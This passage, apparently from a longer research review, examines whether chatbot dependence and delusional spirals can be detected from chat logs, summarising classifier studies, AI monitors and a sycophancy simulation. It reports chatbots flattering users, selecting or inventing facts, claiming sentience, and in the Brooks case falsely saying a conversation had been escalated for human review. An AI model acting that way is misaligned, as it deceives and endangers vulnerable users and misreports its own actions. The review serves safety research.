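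Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with a human labeller's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. This is good agreement for a subjective task, but the person and the model were reading the same transcripts. If a user was dependent and didn't mention it, both would have missed it and given the same rating.

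The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, often with regret. But users who had apparently taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. Still, a company that waited for bad ratings would probably miss many of these users.

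In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why. Users may have become more vulnerable or more willing to confide, or different people may have started giving ratings. Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations, but privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts.

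### What happens when the AI is unavailable?

Under the instructions for rating reliance, long conversations, many sessions, intimate disclosures and questions about every area of life are not evidence of dependency. This rule applies directly to Martin. The rating should depend instead on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the user can function normally, the rating is "none", however much they use it. Evidence of dependency would be a user saying they panic during outages, having tried and failed to manage without the AI, or refusing all other help.

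This rule is sensible, and it protects heavy users who are well. But it is hard for a classifier to apply when it reads only one conversation, because every conversation takes place while the AI is available. The conversation contains evidence about other times only if the user brings them up, for example by describing last week's outage or dreading the next one.

A user who would be fine without the chatbot should therefore get a "none", but a user who couldn't cope without it will usually get one too if they have never said so. The classifier found severe dependency in the text of 1 in 2,500 conversations, and one can't work out from this what share of users are severely dependent. A dependent user who has a hundred conversations a month and mentions the problem in only one contributes 99 that look harmless, but a few people who mention it every day could account for many of the flagged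 conversations.

The examples that Sharma and colleagues gave the classifier show the same difficulty. In one, a user with depression has turned to the AI daily for four months and felt panicked during an outage. In another, a user has discussed a troubled relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. Someone who reads a single transcript learns about the other months only if the user mentions them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interviews and analysis across sessions. Anthropic likewise says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

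Even a truthful answer to the question about unavailability would not always show whether someone is dependent. Under the ICD-11, it is essential to a diagnosis of gaming disorder that gaming has crowded out other parts of life and done damage, while distress on stopping is only an additional feature. Someone might be untroubled by a day's outage but have let their friendships lapse over the year. Under Anthropic's rule, that person could count as not dependent at all, but a clinician using the gaming criteria might be concerned.

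A single conversation can also make someone seem dependent when they are not. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, much like grief, although it can also resemble withdrawal from an addiction. The users who mourned the companion app Soulmate may have been dependent on it, or may have lost something they were fond of. How they were living six months later would be better evidence than what they wrote in the first week.

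### Other things that one conversation leaves out

A single conversation gives no baseline for judging whether a user's life has changed. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues' classifier marked for moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter described a "collapsed support system", in which other help was missing, estranged or rejected. This description shows the user's current situation, but it doesn't distinguish someone who has been alone for ten years from someone who had a full social life a few months earlier.

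A slow harm may also not feel harmful to the person experiencing it. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who began using a chatbot for emotional support about a year before she sought treatment for psychosis. Over several months her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night, while she spoke less to her husband and withdrew from other people. At first she saw no problem. Her mood had improved and she felt understood. An early conversation would have shown a grateful user with an unhappy marriage, and many people like that never become ill. A single case can't establish what caused her illness, and Treuer and Incze acknowledge that emerging psychosis or loneliness may lead people to chatbots.

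Role-play makes a user's words harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues reasonably exclude it from their reliance rating, because otherwise a character's desperation could be counted as the user's. But *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, which draws on discussions in 14 Reddit communities, counts escapist role-play as one of its three types. A person could lose their sleep and their job to a fantasy story that never mentions either. Role-play can also reflect the user's own life. In one group of stories about trauma and suicide, it was mostly unclear whether the content was personal, though a couple of users briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma.

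The Elon University survey found that many users also spread their conversations over several products, and some users in Anthropic's data had built elaborate systems for moving a beloved AI character from one platform to another. If Martin shifted half his evenings to a different app, the first company's records would show his use falling by half, and he would seem to be getting better.

The chatbot also shapes the text that a classifier searches for signs. If it never asks about Martin's friends, they may never come up. If a companion app opens with "I missed you", then "I missed you too" is mostly politeness, and its likelihood ratio is lower than if Martin had said it unprompted. In the conversations with reality distortion potential, Sharma and colleagues most often found users who sought confirmation, received it from Claude and then built on it. A classifier that reads only the user's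 messages would miss Claude's replies, and even one that reads both sides can't determine what the user would have thought or done with a less agreeable chatbot.

### Could the chatbot simply ask?

The problem may be easier than it seems, because the chatbot could ask Martin how he would feel without it and whether he still sees his friends, and his answers could supply the evidence missing from the text. Doctors routinely ask such questions. A validated questionnaire for gaming has only ten items, and Ben readily agreed that gaming was affecting his life once his parents had intervened.

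Some users would also answer frankly if asked. Sharma and colleagues found that, in one group of conversations with moderate attachment, about half of the users called the pattern a problem themselves but continued it. People who repeatedly went to the chatbot for reassurance often admitted that they couldn't help it.

As a rough illustration, suppose a chatbot asked users whether they would struggle without it, and 60% of dependent users and 5% of others said yes. A dependent user would then be 12 times as likely as another user to say yes, and a yes would raise a 1% chance of dependence to about 11%. That is much stronger evidence than one weak remark, and it would justify a careful follow-up. A no would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.4%, but the question would still miss 40% of dependent users.

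Such misses are to be expected because users may not report a problem. The software developer would probably have said that the chatbot was doing her good, and at that stage she would have believed it. Other users would hide the problem. Deceiving people about one's gaming is a proposed sign of the disorder, and the scale of problematic ChatGPT use that Suh and colleagues adapted covers hiding one's use from others. Someone who fears losing the chatbot has another reason not to tell it about the problem. Clinicians face the same evasions, but they can also talk to the parents or ask for a diary.

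Asking still seems well worth trying, because it is the most direct way to learn facts that the text leaves out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users periodically. The wording would need care, because people tend to answer general questions in general terms. Asked whether he still sees his friends, Martin could honestly say yes. Asked when he last saw one, he might say a couple of weeks ago, which is unremarkable unless the chatbot has evidence that in the spring he would have said yesterday.

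## Which signs of dependence can be found in companion chat logs?

Some users write, unprompted, about needing a chatbot. The most thorough attempt to find and count such statements is Nguyen and colleagues' November 2026 study of chats on Character.AI and Replika. They found much affection, trust and comfort-seeking, but almost nothing about losing control or giving up other people, the signs a clinician would most want to know about.

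### How the researchers coded the chats

The chats came from an earlier survey of 303 adult users, 167 of whom agreed to donate their data. Nguyen and colleagues left out people who had sent only screenshots. They also removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play. That left 114 transcripts from 110 adults, with 12,726 user turns.

The researchers used 44 earlier studies to draw up a list of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance. In a separate search, they found 35 relational harms, such as loss of autonomy, isolation and divorce. Coders recorded a harm only if the chat linked it to the AI. They did not record one if, for example, a user was miserable about losing a job and merely told the chatbot so.

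Five of the researchers, from computer science and communication, coded the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript in full and labelled every turn independently, and a label stood only if a majority supported it. Before discussion, their median agreement on the reliance behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for such subtle judgements.

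### What users wrote

The table lists all 14 behaviours. Its last column gives the best F1 that any automatic detector achieved for each one.

| Behaviour | Times coded | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | .848 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | .700 |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 201 | 22 | .912 |
| Depends on the AI emotionally | 178 | 16 | .784 |
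| Defers to the AI on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | .931 |
| Is upset when the AI breaks its role | 42 | 8 | .773 |
| Takes on feelings from the AI | 32 | 9 | .909 |
| Fears losing the AI | 27 | 2 | .955 |
| Makes the AI part of their identity | 26 | 3 | .909 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with the AI | 24 | 6 | .778 |
| Calls the AI better than people or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | .957 |
| Feels less alone because of the AI | 7 | 4 | 1.000 |
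| Has less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | .000 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | .000 |

These behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but only 9.8% of user turns. The first figure is less alarming given how broadly the behaviours are defined. Telling the AI about a family quarrel counts as sharing one's private life, and one user was labelled as treating the AI as a genuine companion for asking a character about its "life as a spy". These two behaviours make up 62% of all the labels, and many contented users would show both.

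Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%. The threshold for this label is low, because a user can meet it by saying that a conversation brought relief. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any single behaviour establishes dependence.

The last two rows bear most directly on social withdrawal and loss of control. Together they account for six labels in 12,726 turns.

### What counted as harm

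Harms appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. More than half of the 117 instances were negative emotions (anger, distress or sadness), and some of these look more like complaints about a bad product than injuries. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking for his name, which made him furious, as a careless human listener might have.

Other cases are more worrying. One user felt guilty about not spending enough time with an AI partner and complained that it no longer seemed to care whether they came back. The same user credited the AI with keeping them alive, so it is hard to say whether the relationship did them more harm or good. Another user was sad that there seemed to be no one but an AI to confide in.

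Harms often occurred alongside reliance behaviours, partly because the coding scheme counts dependence as both. "Dependency" is listed as a harm, with 19 instances, and "emotional dependence" as a behaviour. The two labels coincided 11 times. To show that reliance leads to harm, a study would need to measure a harm that coders could recognise without first noticing the reliance, such as a lost job.

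Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared, including isolation, social exclusion and damage to a person's social network. The coders would have counted a user's withdrawal from other people only if the user mentioned it and connected it with the AI.

### Why spot checks can mislead

A few people wrote most of the messages that showed reliance behaviour. Five transcripts contained 294, 240, 89, 81 and 51 of these messages, or 60.7% of the total. Among the 72 transcripts with at least one, the median was four.

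A reviewer who reads ten of the 114 transcripts in full, chosen at random, would miss all five of the heaviest about 63% of the time and might conclude that reliance is mild and occasional. If the reviewer instead draws single messages at random from the whole pool, about three in five of the relevant ones would come from those five transcripts, so the behaviour could seem more widespread among users than it is.

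Reading a few messages from every user works better, but only where the signs are frequent. In the median transcript with any sign, a quarter of the user's turns had one, so a random sample of five turns would miss them all about a quarter of the time. In the transcript with the lowest share, 1.4%, a random sample of ten turns would miss them all about 86% of the time.

A high count partly reflects a long transcript, so the five heaviest users aren't necessarily the five most dependent. Still, the concentration probably isn't unique to this small sample. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most of their measures of emotional content, most users scored positive in almost none of their conversations, while a small number did so in more than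 half. An average across all users would hide the people a safety team is looking for.

### Can a program find these signs?

Nguyen and colleagues next tested whether language models could reproduce the coders' labels. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate chats to an outside company. For each behaviour, a model received a definition and one user turn, with up to five messages before it and five after, and answered yes or no. Some versions also included seven worked examples from other users.

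The researchers called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least .70 for the behaviour and averaged at least .80 across the "yes" and "no" classes. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. Claims that the AI was better than people were among the easiest to detect, perhaps because users state them outright. Of the twelve, the hardest to detect was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which can look like ordinary friendliness.

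These scores are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 24 combinations of model and prompt for each behaviour and reported the best, without confirming it on a fresh set of chats. For emotional dependence, F1 ranged from .252 to .784 across the combinations, and the weakest detector found only 15% of the real cases. Some of the highest scores also come from very few people. The F1 of .955 for fear of losing the AI shows how well the models recognised that fear as two particular users expressed it. A live system would also be at a disadvantage because the five later messages would not exist yet.

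No detector found any instance of the other two behaviours, having less need to talk to others and returning compulsively. The test had only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few to show whether models have difficulty recognising them. A detector that generally catches a quarter of such statements would still miss all five about 24% of the time. All 24 combinations failed on the same few messages, so this is much weaker evidence than 24 separate failures would be.

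People also found these two behaviours hard to identify. The coders' raw agreement was 56% for compulsive return and 59% for needing others less, compared with 82% for emotional dependence. A program that reads only one message and those around it may be poorly suited to detecting compulsive return. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns over time and users' own reports may capture it better.

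### From the test set to real traffic

Searching for a rare sign produces many false alarms, and emotional dependence on the AI was rare even in these chats. It appeared in 178 of 12,726 user turns (1.4%), compared with 20% of turns in the test sets. Nguyen and colleagues do not estimate precision at the natural rate, so the following estimate uses their figures but is not their own.

The best detector's F1 was .784, so precision and recall can both be taken as about .78. In a test set of 100 positive and 400 negative turns, that means 78 correct flags and 22 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 22/400, or 5.5%. Over all the users' turns, the same rates give:

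Real cases flagged: 0.78 × 178 ≈ 139

False alarms: 0.055 × 12,548 ≈ 690

Precision: 139 / (139 + 690) ≈ 17%

About five of every six flags would be wrong. (The detector's exact precision and recall, .793 and .775, give 18%.)

The true figure may well be higher, because the researchers made the test deliberately hard. Half of the test's negative turns showed some other reliance behaviour, compared with only about 8% of negatives in the full logs. Precision at the natural rate would be about 54% if every false alarm came from those difficult turns, and about 10% if every one came from ordinary turns. The first case is more plausible, since a model is more likely to mistake affection for dependence than to mistake a question about dinner for it.

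An error rate that seems small for one message also adds up for users who send many. At 5.5%, someone who isn't dependent would get five or six false flags in 100 messages. A rule that marks a user after any single flag would therefore mostly pick out people who write a lot. Phang and colleagues note the same bias in their own method, which counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive.

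### What the donated chats leave out

Nearly half of the people in the original survey did not donate their chats, and they may differ from those who did. Someone ashamed of how much they use a companion, for example, would have good reason to keep the logs private. All the donors were English-speaking adults, so the study provides no direct evidence about teenagers.

Removing role-play also cost the study more than a quarter of its transcripts, some of which may have come from users who couldn't stop.

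Most of the dated records are too short to show a habit forming, with a median span of 0.1 days and a median of two sessions. A user who wrote for one evening could show affection or trust, but hardly a failed attempt to stay away. The researchers calculated these medians before removing the role-play, so the spans for the final 114 transcripts may differ.

The largest gap is that the study did not measure the users' lives outside the chat, such as whether they were sleeping, working or seeing friends.

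A much larger collection of conversations helps with scarcity, but not with this last problem. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance. Summaries of these conversations often described compulsive use and users dismissing help from other people. These signs evidently do appear in chat logs, but a researcher may need more than a million conversations to collect enough examples for a proper test.

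### AI observers that watch the conversation

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, built and tested a second AI system that monitors a chat as it happens. After every message, it rereads the whole dialogue for signs of a "parasocial" relationship, a one-sided bond with a persona that can't return it. The system uses Claude Opus 4.1 to assess each message five times and blocks the conversation only if all five assessments find such signs.

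On 30 invented dialogues of 20 messages each, this rule caught all ten parasocial dialogues and passed the ten neutral ones and the ten in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic. A majority vote wrongly blocked six of the ten sycophantic dialogues. These false alarms came much later in the dialogue than the correct detections, which suggests that false alarms could be a problem in long relationships, because every further message is another chance for an error.

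The perfect score is weak evidence that the observer can detect slow harm. Claude both wrote and judged the dialogues, and the observer detected the parasocial ones within 2.2 exchanges on average. It detected one from the opening message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted. It would find no such signs in Martin's first two messages.

Rereading the whole dialogue after each new message also takes a lot of computation. In each of its five passes, the observer processes 210 messages for a 20-message dialogue, and would process about two million for a 2,000-message dialogue. Rath and colleagues note that the system could save work by stopping as soon as one judgement is negative.

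*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a supervisor that monitors the chatbot instead of the user. It looks for replies that encourage over-attachment, validate withdrawal from other people or use guilt to prolong a chat. The researchers gave 100 invented prompts to five models, and a psychotherapist judged the replies. SHIELD caught 59% of the inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety model that they tried in the same role, caught none, so filters built for other dangers may be no use for detecting these replies.

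Monitoring the chatbot's replies lets the company correct a bad one without assessing the user's mental state. But SHIELD was tested only on single exchanges, so its performance over a long relationship is unknown.

Researchers often rely on invented conversations because real ones are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon team that wants to spot unhealthy attachment early is working from court documents and simulated users for this reason. Court cases show how some relationships escalated, but because they are a selection of the worst outcomes, they can't show how often relationships with the same early signs did not escalate.

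### Checking the text against the person

A stronger test compares what people write in their chats with what they report outside them. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied 981 volunteers who used ChatGPT for four weeks and filled in questionnaires. They ran 25 classifiers on the chats, including one for potential dependence and one for problematic use. Volunteers who reported at the start that they were lonelier or socialised less tended to show more emotional cues in their chats. The researchers saw no similar pattern for initial scores on emotional dependence and problematic use.

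That result is discouraging for detecting dependence from text, but not decisive. Many of the volunteers had assigned topics, which would have changed what they wrote. Newer models may also classify the text more accurately, and the questionnaires are themselves fallible.

For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. On average, conversations about loneliness or isolation made up 2.2% of the total for people with at least moderate symptoms and 0.8% for the others. The first group also had more of its conversations late at night (14.2%, compared with 9.7%).

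These differences were too small to identify individuals. Given one person from each group, the best language-based model would rank the person with more symptoms higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It flagged 49% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with about 25% of the whole sample.

This result concerns depression rather than dependence, and the model mainly counted kinds of words, so one that follows the meaning of a conversation might do better. But even with whole chat histories, hundreds of people and a measure from outside the chat, Sehgal and colleagues judged the result too weak for screening. Nguyen and colleagues' detectors have not yet undergone a test of that kind.

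## How do delusions grow over long exchanges, and could they be noticed early?

Someone who comes to hold a false belief usually talks about it to the chatbot, while someone who is losing touch with friends may never mention it. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and report that the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 like it.

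By the end of a delusional episode, evidence of it appears throughout the chat. The delusion is harder to notice early because it may begin as curiosity, fiction or ordinary enthusiasm.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore and colleagues' Stanford-led study of 19 harmed users. The researchers invited volunteers through an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026, and the Human Line Project passed on further chat logs after removing identifying details. The researchers kept only logs that were in English, that they could parse and that contained some sign of delusion.

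One person supplied 121,415 of the messages in the logs, or 31%, while five people supplied only one conversation each. Of the messages with a recorded model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

The researchers read samples from every log and drew up 53 descriptions of things a user or chatbot might write, then cut them to 28 over several rounds of discussion. A psychiatrist on the team guided the work. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared each message with the remaining 28, using the three messages before it as context.

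More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were labelled sycophantic (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%). Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in about 65% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. The 37.5% figure is unreliable, because Gemini applied that label to 13 messages in a test sample and a majority of the human raters agreed on only four of them.

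The label for claims of sentience was much more reliable, with raters agreeing on 13 of 14. By that label, chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and did so with all but one of the participants. All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Moore as saying that some believed they had found "a uniquely conscious chatbot". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

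Both themes were also linked to long conversations. Moore and colleagues counted how many messages followed each message, and compared messages with and without a given label at the same relative point in a conversation. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The result shows only that romance and sentience come up more often in long conversations. A message halfway through a conversation has half the conversation left, so at any fixed relative point, more remaining messages means a longer conversation. The pattern could be because such messages keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed both chat for longer and raise these subjects more.

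The researchers' summaries of the logs show more clearly how the delusions began. One participant asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third brought the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. The opening topic is almost useless as a warning sign, because many people ask chatbots about careers and physics without harm.

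### How selected evidence can mislead a rational user

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether sycophancy alone could lead someone to a confident false belief. They simulated a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, so that careless thinking could not be the cause. The user is trying to decide between two claims, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out 50% sure of each. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Every round of conversation has four steps:

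1. The user voices an opinion, chosen in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as items from the day's news. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents one if necessary.
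4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the user's odds for that belief by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5. The user needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety to go from 50% to 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call reaching 99% within the conversation a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

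A sycophantic chatbot that never invents facts can still strengthen a false belief by choosing which true facts to report. Only 40% of the facts support the false belief, but if the chatbot draws two, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. That is how often the chatbot will support the false belief when the user voices it. As her confidence rises, she voices the belief more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to support it. Once she is more than about 71% sure, the next report is more likely to confirm the false belief than to contradict it.

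With these settings and no limit on the number of rounds, a chatbot that always selects facts this way has roughly a 15% chance of bringing the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with about 0.8% for an impartial chatbot.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. They also tested a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is while weighing the evidence.

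| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unwarned | Rise with sycophancy to half of all conversations |
| True facts only | Unwarned | Fewer, but above the impartial level even at 10% sycophancy |
| May invent facts | Warned | Far fewer, but above the impartial level at 10–50% sycophancy |
| True facts only | Warned | Still few, but above the impartial level from 20% sycophancy upwards |

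Both measures help, but neither removes the risk. A warned user quickly recognises a chatbot that flatters all the time and discounts what it tells her, so moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to her than extreme sycophancy. She also finds selected truths harder to detect than inventions, so the chatbot that flattered with selected truths misled warned users more often than the one that made things up. This fits what happened to Torres and to Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both continued to spiral even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

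Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people will be too. That seems right about reasoning, but their ideal reasoner has a disadvantage that most people don't, because all her evidence comes from the chatbot. A real user can ask a doctor, read a newspaper or mention the idea to a friend who doubts it. Someone who has withdrawn from other people has fewer such checks, which is one way that withdrawal could make a delusion worse.

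The simulation also explains only how confidence in a false belief grows. Its user would give up the belief if she received enough evidence against it, whereas a delusion, by definition, persists despite such evidence.

### Influences that add up and fade

In that simulation, the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, and its own earlier messages have no effect. Real language models generate each reply from the conversation so far, including any strange claims in their own earlier messages.

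Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure this effect along with three others. They took logs from 19 people in the Stanford project, 390,447 messages in this case, and labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Then they estimated how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. The equations are:

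log-odds of a delusional user message = α_H + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

log-odds of a delusional chatbot message = α_C + β_HC × z_HC + β_CC × z_CC

H stands for the human and C for the chatbot, and the first letter of each pair is the source of the influence. The α terms set how likely a delusional message is when there is no earlier influence. Each z is the influence that has built up along one pathway, and its β converts that influence into log-odds. The influence is updated at every turn:

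z_t = e^(−λ) × (z_(t−1) + u_t)

Here u_t is the number of new delusional messages from the source since the last update, and λ sets how quickly their influence fades. The influence has a half-life of ln 2/λ, measured in turns taken by the person or chatbot being influenced. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

The β for user-to-chatbot influence is large, but it applies before any fading, and that pathway fades fastest. The two "odds" columns below, calculated from the paper's estimates, account for fading. They give the factor by which a single delusional message multiplies the odds of another in the first and third messages it can affect.

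| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Odds, next message | Odds, third message | Average built-up influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect has almost disappeared two replies later. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional replies fades slowly enough to build up. When no earlier delusional message is influencing it, the average chatbot in the sample has about a 7% chance of giving a delusional reply. That chance rises to about 17% after one delusional reply, 29% after two in a row, 41% after three and about 60% after five. A long unbroken run would bring it to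 80%, even if the user wrote nothing delusional during the run.

In the actual logs, the largest accumulated influence by far was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. At about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence had raised the odds of a delusional message at least 7.4-fold. Users' influence on themselves was that strong at only 2.8% of their messages. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp, brief increases in delusional messages, which the chatbot then sustains. If they are right, sycophancy explains only part of the problem, because a chatbot that stopped flattering its users could still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it had already written.

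The researchers also tested whether chatbots influence users at all or merely echo them. Removing the chatbot-to-user pathway made the statistical model fit significantly worse (χ² = 2,988, three degrees of freedom). In a dataset this large, though, even slight effects are statistically significant, and the pathway improved the overall log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by only about 1%.

Earlier chatbot messages help to predict the user's later messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Economists call this kind of evidence Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages cause the user's. A falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. The most obvious alternative explanation is the topic. If a user spends an evening on a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot may write one delusional message after another simply because the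 subject hasn't changed.

The labelling may also have strengthened the pattern. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so one delusional message could have affected how the next was labelled. Mehta and colleagues note that their analysis treats every label as correct. A proper experiment would have to try to make people delusional, which they rightly rule out as unethical.

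### What one message can reveal

Delusional content is far more visible in text than withdrawal or loss of control, which hardly ever came up in the companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, which all came from people with delusions, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A reviewer who opened one of these logs at random would probably find an example quickly.

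Recognising such a message is still a matter of judgement. Three people rated each message in the test sample, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only .53 for user messages and .60 for chatbot messages. The automatic labels matched the majority rating about as well as one could expect, with a precision of .67 and recall of .80 for user messages, and .75 and .82 for chatbot messages. These figures come from only 20 messages of each kind, so a few different ratings would change them considerably.

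Raters disagree partly because they have to decide what the writer believes. The definition covers apparent belief in things that are impossible or highly implausible, but not jokes, metaphors, hypotheticals or stories. The raters almost always agreed on whether a user had said they felt alone (.93), because that only requires reading what the user wrote.

Fiction makes early detection especially hard. One participant in the Stanford study started by using the chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A user might write "she is waiting for me on the other side" as dialogue in the first week and believe it by the tenth. There may be no delusion to detect at first, and by the time the user's messages clearly show one, the user may already be convinced.

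Mehta and colleagues stress that even a perfect label would describe only the content of a message, not the writer's conviction or distress. Growing conviction would be easier to notice from what the user does about the belief, such as writing to a space agency or giving up a job, provided they mention it.

Warning signs are easier to find in the chatbot's own messages, which the SHIELD supervisor also checks. If a chatbot tells a user that it has a soul, the company can count that as a fault whether the user believes the claim, doubts it or is writing a novel. Human raters agreed quite well on which messages made such claims (.79).

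### The Allan Brooks transcripts

A former OpenAI safety researcher tried this approach on the real case of Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It also encouraged him to build science-fiction devices and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. Fortune (2025) reports that the episode left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

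With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the full transcripts, which contain more than a million words. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published with the MIT Media Lab. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. Both figures come from one sample of 200 messages, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

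Before Brooks's spiral began, OpenAI already had tools that could flag this behaviour. It had published them in March, and he was using the chatbot in May. But OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice, and Adler ran them only afterwards. OpenAI could have noticed that one user was receiving agreement in almost every reply without doing new research or diagnosing Brooks.

The 85% rate might not have singled Brooks out, because ChatGPT also agrees a great deal with people who ask for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. If the same classifier flagged 5% of ChatGPT's messages to ordinary users, a rate of 85% would be a strong warning. If it flagged 70%, the warning would be weak, and OpenAI would have learned more about ChatGPT in general than about Brooks. The affirmation of uniqueness seems more telling, because few people asking about a spreadsheet are told they are exceptional,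 but it needs the same comparison.

Brooks eventually realised what had happened and tried to report it. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for review, that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had added a flag of its own. But OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. When Brooks wrote to the company's support team, its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered.

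This user had recognised the problem, described it as psychological harm and offered the evidence, but the company still missed his report. A better classifier would not have fixed that, because he had already given the company a clear warning.

### How newer models respond to the same conversations

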